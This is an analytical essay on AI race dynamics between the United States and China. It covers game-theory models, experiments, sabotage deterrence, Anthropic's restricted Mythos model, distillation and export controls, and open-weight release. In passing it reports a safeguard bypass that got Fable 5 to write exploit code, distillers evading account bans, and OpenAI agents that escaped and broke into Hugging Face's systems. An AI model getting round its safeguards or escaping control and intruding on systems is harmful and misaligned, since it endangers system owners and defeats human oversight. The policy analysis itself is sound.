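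Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical examples. President Eisenhower had not been in a hurry to launch a satellite, but he made the American programme a priority after the public launch of Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to race. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists were still publishing their results. They became secretive as a bomb began to look feasible. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and other explanations are possible. A satellite is also much easier to show the public than a bomb.

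The same paper considers a race in which the eventual loser can cause a disaster too, for instance by running its own dangerous tests. Each side's precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer of them. This is closer to frontier AI than a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since a laboratory in second place can also lose control of a model.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states over time. Both states keep learning, and in every period each can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower does not gamble on deploying early. A hostile follower that is fairly close behind will cut corners on safety, because that is its only chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare this follower to a runner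 who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. In that situation, the danger falls if the follower catches up.

This complicates Anthropic's case for a long American lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a large and visible lead lets the leader be careful. But if China is hostile enough and remains capable, export controls that keep it just behind could put it in the position where it benefits from being reckless. A lead too large to overcome would avoid this, as would parity, but a lead of four to seven months might not. Nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units.

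*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that safety research can increase the total risk. If researchers make a powerful system somewhat safer, a state that was afraid to deploy it may go ahead. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. That level is lower for bitter enemies, who have more reason to deploy dangerous systems anyway.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The companies need not be in rival countries. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous when it does. If the industry is large enough, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can help in some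 circumstances.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) examines why the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic, when an investor facing great uncertainty normally does well to wait. The paper models the race as a contest to act first, in which the losses from a failure can far exceed the money invested. Waiting is less valuable in such a contest because a rival may win in the meantime.

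### An experiment with an artificial race

While these models describe what rational players would do, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports what real people did. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps.

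Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately: 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. The game had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner could lose everything in a setback. The risk was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

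Two players who always chose safe moves for nine rounds would each score 59 points. If both always chose unsafe moves, each could expect about 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Unsafe play was therefore slightly better for both players in the low-risk group and far worse in the high-risk group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance their predictions that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict unsafe moves. Neither prediction held, and the difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups was close to zero. They added the 10 percent group later. Most of their results suggest that this group played less safely than the others, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

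They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to copy their opponents. If a player had just moved safely and was in an average position, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise an even chance of moving unsafely to about 65 percent. The researchers' preregistered method gave a weaker effect, about 1.3 times the odds, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

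The evidence on falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. When the player had just moved unsafely, each step ahead was instead estimated to raise those odds. Every group faced a competitor, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without one.

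In the game, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. An AI catastrophe would also hurt the rival and everyone else, so each side has a reason to want the other to be careful, but each can also impose risks on people who gain nothing from the race. The game is also weak evidence of how companies or states behave, because its players were people playing online for small sums, without a company's board, lawyers and regulators or a state's spies and ability to negotiate. Still, the result makes it plausible that one developer's shortcuts encourage another's.

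### Experiments on race framing

Politicians use the idea of a race to argue against regulation, as Abiri documents, but few experiments seem to have varied this framing. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the most relevant one, a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by researchers at the University of Oxford. They randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short news articles or, as a control, no article. The first article urged investment to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to war. The third combined Musk's warning with Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for all humanity.

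The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. The article with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The other articles, including the one that urged Americans to stay ahead, made little difference to either answer. Between 12 and 14 percent of each group gave no opinion (survey, *Appendix C*), so the articles do not seem to have affected who answered.

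All four groups, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compared different messages about a race and cannot show what people would have said if nobody had mentioned one. Many respondents also saw no conflict between the two policies, and agreement with one was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the other.

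*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on a forum for people interested in AI risk, describes a smaller test in which 42 people estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in four ways. About half first had to imagine being president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. With about 21 people in each group, the test could reliably detect only a large effect. It also measured forecasts of cooperation rather than willingness to cooperate.

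Opinion polls suggest that wording matters. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 percent of Americans gave the importance of leading in AI the highest possible score, but the pollsters did not ask what people would give up for that lead. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), voters had to choose, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The polls do not isolate the effect of wording because they used different questions and samples, about a year apart.

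War games come closer to the situation decision-makers face. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes years of running Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Players representing China usually took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, and players representing companies behaved least responsibly. But the organisers did not randomly assign some groups to a race and others to a different scenario. The players' choices also reflect their beliefs about China, and Chinese officials might act differently.

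### Giving the rival a reason to attack

In many of these games, a state that was falling behind eventually started a conflict that made careful safety work futile. The players feared that the leader would otherwise lock in its power and values permanently. This is a strategic objection to racing, because the closer one side gets to a decisive advantage, the more reason the other has to stop it by force.

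An attack makes sense when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than the loss it is expected to cause. Suppose a government thinks its rival's project has a 30 percent chance of ending in permanent domination, which it counts as a loss of 100. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing this, it is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. A secret cyberattack with an expected loss of 5 would then be justified, but a missile strike with an expected loss of 60, because it risked nuclear war, would not. If the chance of domination rose to 90 percent, the attack would be worth 45. The missile strike would still be a mistake, but much more aggressive sabotage would be justified.

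Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, such as cyberattacks on training runs or, in extreme cases, physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter both sides from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

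In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage, China has reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival. If it would not, the main reason for racing disappears. Anyone who wants to race for that advantage therefore has to explain why China would not respond. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* adds that other states would be threatened even if the winner meant them no harm, because the winner might lose control of its system.

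*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that there might be no major risk of war if American secrecy kept China from seeing that the United States was building superintelligence, or if the taboo against war were strong enough. Secrecy is unreliable, however, because a project on this scale would be hard to hide, and a government that discovered it late might assume the worst about its purpose.

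Others deny that the leader would gain so much. Some analysts fear that AI could find a country's hidden submarines and missile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon answers, as Rendall and colleagues report, that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Still others expect spies to steal the leader's advances before it can use them. If these views are right, the rival has less reason to attack. But Rendall and colleagues point out that mistaken fears can also make a government quick to attack in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might even automate its decision to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

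An attack might also fail. The leader could spread its chips across many sites and keep copies of its model's weights, so that destroying one data centre would only delay it. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq to prevent Saddam Hussein from building nuclear weapons, and his government responded by putting more effort into a secret programme. Iraq had no nuclear weapons at the time, but the United States and China both have them now. The threat of nuclear retaliation makes an open attack much less likely than in 1981, but it does less to deter sabotage that the victim cannot trace.

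The historical evidence on whether arms races lead to war is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite early studies that linked rapid arming to war and a later one that found no such link for nuclear build-ups. These studies mostly concern races to accumulate existing weapons, not to invent new ones. A model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe is more relevant. In it, a state's estimate of when its rival will finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of a weapons programme does. If that carries over to AI, announcing that superintelligence is a year or two away could be more dangerous than building it.

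Slowing the race may not be the only answer to sabotage. In RAND's 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, contributors disagree about whether the greater danger lies in the race or in the uncertain period before AGI arrives. One of them, Sarah Kreps, argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for miscalculation, but also less time to agree on rules or correct mistakes.

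Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. They think it could deliver most of the benefits people expect from racing, at much lower risk. Barnett and Scher list measures this might involve, including sharing the benefits of AI, developing defensive technology and exchanging information so that each side can see what the other is doing. Exchanging information is incompatible with relying on secrecy to prevent an attack, so a government would have to decide early which it trusted more.

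## Rivalry as a reason to restrict a model

In February 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America and Europe to stop publishing research on nuclear chain reactions. He feared that German physicists would use it to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, and that spring it published two papers showing that a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Within days of the second paper, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a new kind of explosive.

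Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and Enrico Fermi's measurements at Columbia University suggested that graphite would work. Szilard pressed him to withhold the result. Fermi thought this was absurd but gave in. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite that probably contained impurities and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project came to depend on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers later attacked. The secrecy may have mattered less than it seems, because Mark Walker's history of the project shows that the German army knew purer graphite might work and thought it would cost too much.

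A rival can also learn from a halt in publication. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Stalin's government also had warnings from its spies, who had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941.

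An AI developer would find it even harder to hide a model like Claude Mythos Preview while using it to fix software around the world. Anyone can see how many security fixes a software maker publishes, and Chinese intelligence would have learned something from a sudden increase, much as Flyorov did from what was missing in the journals. Anthropic announced the model openly, and within three months, as Shen reported, Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 was calling for a Chinese equivalent. A developer that restricts a model can keep a rival from getting its weights and answers, but probably can't keep the rival from learning that such a model is possible.

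### What restriction can achieve

Restricting a model is meant to help in three ways. It denies the rival direct use of the model. It also prevents distillation, because the rival cannot train its own model on answers it does not receive. And it gives defenders a preparation window, the time after they get a capability and before anyone can use it without safeguards.

These aims conflict. Denial and protection from distillation work best when very few people can use the model, but defenders need wide access to use the window well. Anthropic started with about 50 organisations. Two months later, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Checking that none of them works for a hostile government would be very difficult.

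How much a restriction denies rivals also depends on what competitors sell. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI reports that sceptics thought the two were equally good on a range of hacking tests. The public could use GPT-5.5, though with safeguards. If the sceptics were right, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview denied Chinese hackers only the help that OpenAI's safeguards blocked.

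### Project Glasswing

The companies that received Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing in April 2026 included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports much of the free software the internet runs on, was also a partner. Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others rely on, so that one repair would protect millions of users. It offered free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

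It illustrated the need with flaws that maintainers had already repaired. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which most servers run, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed on launch day that the restriction was needed.

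By 22 May the partners had fixed many flaws in their own software. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Fixing open-source software was much slower. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws. Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 of these by hand. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already struggling with worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

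In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme a public relations success. He denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models, thought it strange that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details. Anthropic's answer to the last objection is reasonable, because publishing a flaw before users have the patch helps attackers. But outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for most of the 10,000 serious flaws.

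Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches. Many maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and open-source maintainers were overloaded.

Later figures suggest that the overload was a large part of the problem. The security company VulnCheck (2026) found that, five months into the programme, Anthropic had 26,153 findings, most of which nobody had yet checked by hand, and had told maintainers about only around 2,500. Only 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic (2026) reported in its public ledger of flaws that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12 percent. About half of the 5,087 had reached maintainers since VulnCheck's count, so their 90 days were not up. But even if every known patch was for an older flaw, the patches would cover only about a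 quarter of the older flaws.

### How long the window lasted

AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, and presented this lag as a measure of how long defenders have to prepare. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, that time would have run out between 7 August and 7 November. AISI had not assumed that the lag would apply to Mythos Preview, because it had measured it using older models.

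At the early end of that range, open-weight models had caught up on only some tasks. Kimi K3 completed no full attacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench in July. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published on 25 August, rivalled Claude Mythos 5 only at finding flaws.

The rest of the gap closed in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, despite the curbs on its hacking skills described in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

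The window was therefore about four and a half months long for finding flaws and about seven for attacking networks. Defenders who got access later had less time:

| When a defender got access | Time until GLM-5.3's weights | Time until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April, with the first partners | 4.6 months | about 7 months |
| 2 June, when about 150 organisations joined | 2.8 months | about 5 months |
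| 6 October, when Anthropic widened access for security teams | none | about 1 month |

The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Attacks on these suppliers would do some of the most harm, and repairs there take among the longest, but they had less time with the model than organisations that had joined earlier. Most organisations worldwide never had access to the model and had to wait for others to release patches.

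Patching uses up much of the window. Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw on 22 May. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, so the patch would have appeared around 5 June. Anthropic normally waits about another 45 days, until 20 July in this case, before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. A user who installed it by then would have been safe from the flaw before GLM-5.3 came out. But if the maintainer needed the full 90 days, the patch would have arrived on 20 August, five days before GLM-5.3's weights.

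Maintainers have written the 629 patches in the ledger, but Anthropic does not know how many users have installed them, and it acknowledges that there is often a long delay. A patch that nobody installs can make things worse, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes.

A window of a few months is useful to organisations that know how to use it. A company that owns its code can repair it quickly. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Defenders can also use the time for measures that do not depend on a particular patch, such as requiring two-factor authentication and keeping logs that reveal intruders. But in 2026, a few months was too short to patch much of the open-source software that everyone relies on.

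### Distillation

Anthropic made its most detailed allegations about distillation on 23 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

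Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the developers allegedly bought it from resellers that each controlled a large network of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting answers for an unreleased model. MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

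A distiller can collect a model's reasoning and grades as well as its finished answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind an answer and to grade answers against a list of criteria. Written-out reasoning can teach another model to reason step by step. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and a grader scores each attempt, so a good grader can improve a model without showing it a correct answer.

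Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The records are private, so outsiders cannot check this evidence. Anthropic also uses the allegations to argue for tighter chip controls, which would hurt its competitors. But it reports that other companies saw some of the same people doing the same things on their services.

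It is easier to establish that distillation happened than how much it mattered. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but the number of exchanges alone is not enough to establish this. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek collected about 300 million tokens and MiniMax about 26 billion, whereas developers train large models on trillions. This comparison probably understates the effect of distillation, because developers use distilled answers late in training, when a few good examples can change a model a great deal. Even so, it seems unlikely that DeepSeek owed most of its ability to 150,000 exchanges with Claude.

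People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Anthropic accepts the method but objects to competitors using it through false accounts. Fortune (2026) covered the accusations as a dispute about where "industry standard practice begins". American developers trained their models on huge amounts of writing by people who had not agreed to it, so their complaints about unauthorised copying get limited sympathy.

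In response, Anthropic built systems to detect suspicious patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts. It shared the warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers, and worked on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. It also tightened identity checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because distillers had often posed as them, though these checks also burden honest users in those groups.

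Restricting a model altogether is a stronger defence, but Anthropic continued to restrict only hacking skills. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block dangerous requests. A distiller could therefore still try to copy Fable 5's ordinary coding and reasoning skills, which were the main source of Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

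### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after that release, the US government restricted both models. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

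Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) blamed a misunderstanding and said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the test with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

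If those results are right, the order did not deny China anything related to the Amazon finding, because Anthropic already refused to sell its models there and a Chinese developer already had a model that could do the same thing. The government's best defence is that nobody could be sure of this on 12 June. A method that reveals one minor flaw may reveal many, and officials can undo a shutdown far more easily than an attack. That is a good argument for a pause of a few days while experts check, but a weaker one for a pause of 18 days or for acting without telling the company what the danger was.

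Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China but had never sent one this broad.

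Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk, but it knew of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner.

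Mayer Brown also questioned whether the department had the power to do this. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and customers of a closed model receive only its answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would probably not be needed if it already had that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order went beyond the law.

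On 26 June the government eased the order, letting a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It withdrew the order on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

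Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models, faster reports of serious safeguard failures, and computing power for joint research. At the government's request, another American developer began releasing its next models to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it gave officials more say in who gets a new model first.

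According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to. This makes it hard to know how much rivalry with China influenced the decision. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes.

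Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". This criticism has some merit. A developer that cites a dangerous rival as a reason to restrict its own model gives officials a reason to restrict it further, and they may set different limits than the developer would.

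### The Chinese model that helped an American company

Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block defenders. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, including attack commands and malicious code, to find out what the agents had done.

Hugging Face first sent this material to leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and completed the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists another advantage, that the attacker's data and the stolen passwords never left the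 company's systems.

The intruder worked without such limits. Safeguards that stop attackers and defenders equally would not change the balance between them, but an attacker can get around safeguards by switching to an open-weight model, removing them or using stolen access. A defender can also switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, if it has the skill and the computers to run a large one, but hospitals and small towns usually have neither.

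Hugging Face said explicitly that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised other organisations to choose and test a model they could run themselves before they needed it. Anthropic responded in October by letting security teams apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer blocked requests. This should prevent many refusals like the ones Hugging Face met, but only for organisations that apply before an attack.

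### Allies, researchers and customers

Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released the model, but the order treated the British the same as the Chinese. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, could not understand why a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from American models. When the government relaxed the order on 26 June, it approved only American organisations, and foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. A restriction aimed at China ought to help these foreign defenders, because attackers kept out of American networks may turn to less prepared countries.

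The order also shut out foreign researchers who work for American AI companies. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. The order lasted only 18 days, so it is unlikely to have caused many to leave by itself, but a permanent one might. China would then gain some of the people who build frontier models, while losing access to two models it was already not supposed to have.

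People who favour restriction can reply that these problems came from a badly designed order. A government could restrict access for particular countries or buyers and exempt allies from the start. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish a technical threshold for dangerous models, so every developer would know in advance when the rules apply. A developer would also need time to build a way to check who its users are, which Anthropic did not have on 12 June.

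Customers would still worry even with a better design. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday evening without warning, because of a decision that neither they nor Anthropic had any say in. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. But foreign companies had learned that Washington could cut them off from the best American models at any time. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once a customer has downloaded it, and in the summer of 2026 the most capable open-weight models were Chinese.

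## Rivalry as a reason to release a model openly

Some people in Washington and Beijing think it matters a great deal which country's open-weight models customers use, so they see rivalry as a reason to publish weights.

Developers can publish research and news about their models as well as weights, and each helps a rival differently. Published weights give a rival a finished model, though most developers who release them don't publish the training data. Published research, such as a new training method, saves a rival experiments, but only a rival with enough chips can use it. News about what a model can do, or about an accident, can show a rival what is possible, as OpenAI's release of o1 did for DeepSeek, and how far behind it is, but doesn't provide the model or the method.

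### The American case

The American argument starts from the assumption that much of the world will build on free models whatever happens, because they are cheap and adaptable and let users keep their data at home. If American companies sell only closed models, the free ones will be Chinese, so it is better for American companies to publish some too.

Meta made this case first. It gave its Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights to the public. Meta chose to publish later versions. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered the objection that China would benefit. In a passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, he wrote that America's adversaries were good at espionage and could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive, so closing the models would shut out universities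 and start-ups but not China.

Publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone, however, whereas a spy agency that steals them has little reason to share them with criminals. A company can also make theft harder by improving its security. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army described a military tool called ChatBIT, built on an early Llama model that they did not have to steal. Meta replied that this broke its terms of use, and that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI.

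OpenAI changed its position on open weights after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been on the wrong side of history. In July the White House's AI Action Plan argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. Two weeks later OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, and Altman said he wanted the world to build on open American technology based on democratic values.

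It is less clear what the winning country gains. Open weights give it less leverage than closed models do, because it cannot cut off users' access. A model can spread political views, and CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims far more often than American models did. But users can retrain an open model. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, the American company Perplexity published a retrained version meant to answer questions that the original avoided.

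More lasting influence may come from developers' habits and the chips they use. Developers who build on a model learn its quirks, write tools for it and prefer hardware that runs it well. If Chinese models worked best on Huawei's chips, their popularity could help Huawei sell chips abroad. This advantage would build gradually, and ordinary commercial competition could reverse it. The United States would also find it hard to gain this kind of influence while keeping a long lead, because an American developer that published the world's best model would give Chinese developers a free copy to run, study and improve. The country can therefore pursue both goals only if its open models stay some way behind its closed ones.

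### American companies and Washington in late 2026

Meta has changed its position on open release twice. In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg warned about the risks of superintelligence and said Meta would have to be careful about what it published (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 the company kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described this as a clean break with Llama.

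Four months later Meta published Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, with an essay by Mark Zuckerberg. He opposed restricting foreign open models and asked Washington to remove obstacles for American ones (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). Reuters reports that he also criticised the idea that AI is so dangerous that it is safe only under extremely concentrated control. He promised that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them (Axios, 2026, *Zuckerberg*).

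On 15 October Meta published a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run on a powerful desktop computer. The title compares it only with American models. Reflection AI, an American start-up in which Nvidia had invested about $800 million, had published its first open-weight model earlier that month.

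In July, when officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, the wider industry had backed open weights in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter began with 25 signatories and had 235 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Mistral, a French company, was among the first to sign. The letter argues that America will lead by spreading AI through factories, hospitals and schools, and that no single frontier model will decide who leads. It never mentions China directly, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

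Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its view. Nvidia sells more chips when more models exist, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to closed models. OpenAI and Google signed anyway, but Anthropic did not.

Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated one. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. Such a government could secretly train a model for its army whether or not its companies publish weights. His second fear is misuse by criminals, who would not obey a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. He wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, in addition to the measures on chips and distillation that Anthropic has long sought.

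Amodei's reply is persuasive about a ban, but his alternative also has a gap, because a US testing law would not bind a developer in Beijing. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too.

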